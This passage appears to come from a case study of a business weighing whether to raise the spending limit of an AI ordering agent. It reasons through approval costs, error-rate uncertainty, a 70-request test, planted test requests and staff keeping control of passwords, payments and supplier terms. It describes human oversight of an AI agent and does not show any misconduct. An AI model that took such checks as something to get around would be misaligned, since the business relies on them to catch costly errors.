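The operations manager would like to raise the order limit to $6,000, because 38 of the 100 requests were between $5,000 and $6,000 and she found only one of them wrong. A careful approval would take about nine minutes, or $6 of her time, and might catch nine wrong orders in ten. A wrong order costs about $100 to return, so careful approval is worthwhile only if more than about one order in 15 (6.7%) is wrong. Requiring an error rate of 1% would therefore be unnecessarily strict. But with one error found in 38 orders, the true rate could still be 12%, and her approvals this quarter are poor evidence because she made them quickly.

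They keep the limit at $5,000 and set a test for the next 70 requests of this size. The bookkeeper will check each original proposal against later sales, and if no more than one was wrong, they will raise the limit. At the present rate, the test will take about 20 weeks. Changing the model would restart it.

During the takeover, two orders were late because only the ordering service had the supplier's password, so the staff get their own login. It isn't clear who was right on the eight practice orders with larger differences, so the bookkeeper will compare them with sales in February. People keep control of payments and supplier terms, and both employees sign a renewal that lasts until 30 April.

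The sample took four hours, the takeover five and a half, the practice orders two and a half, the planted requests one, and the meeting two. At $40 an hour, those 15 hours cost $600, or about $2.30 for each order the agent placed alone.
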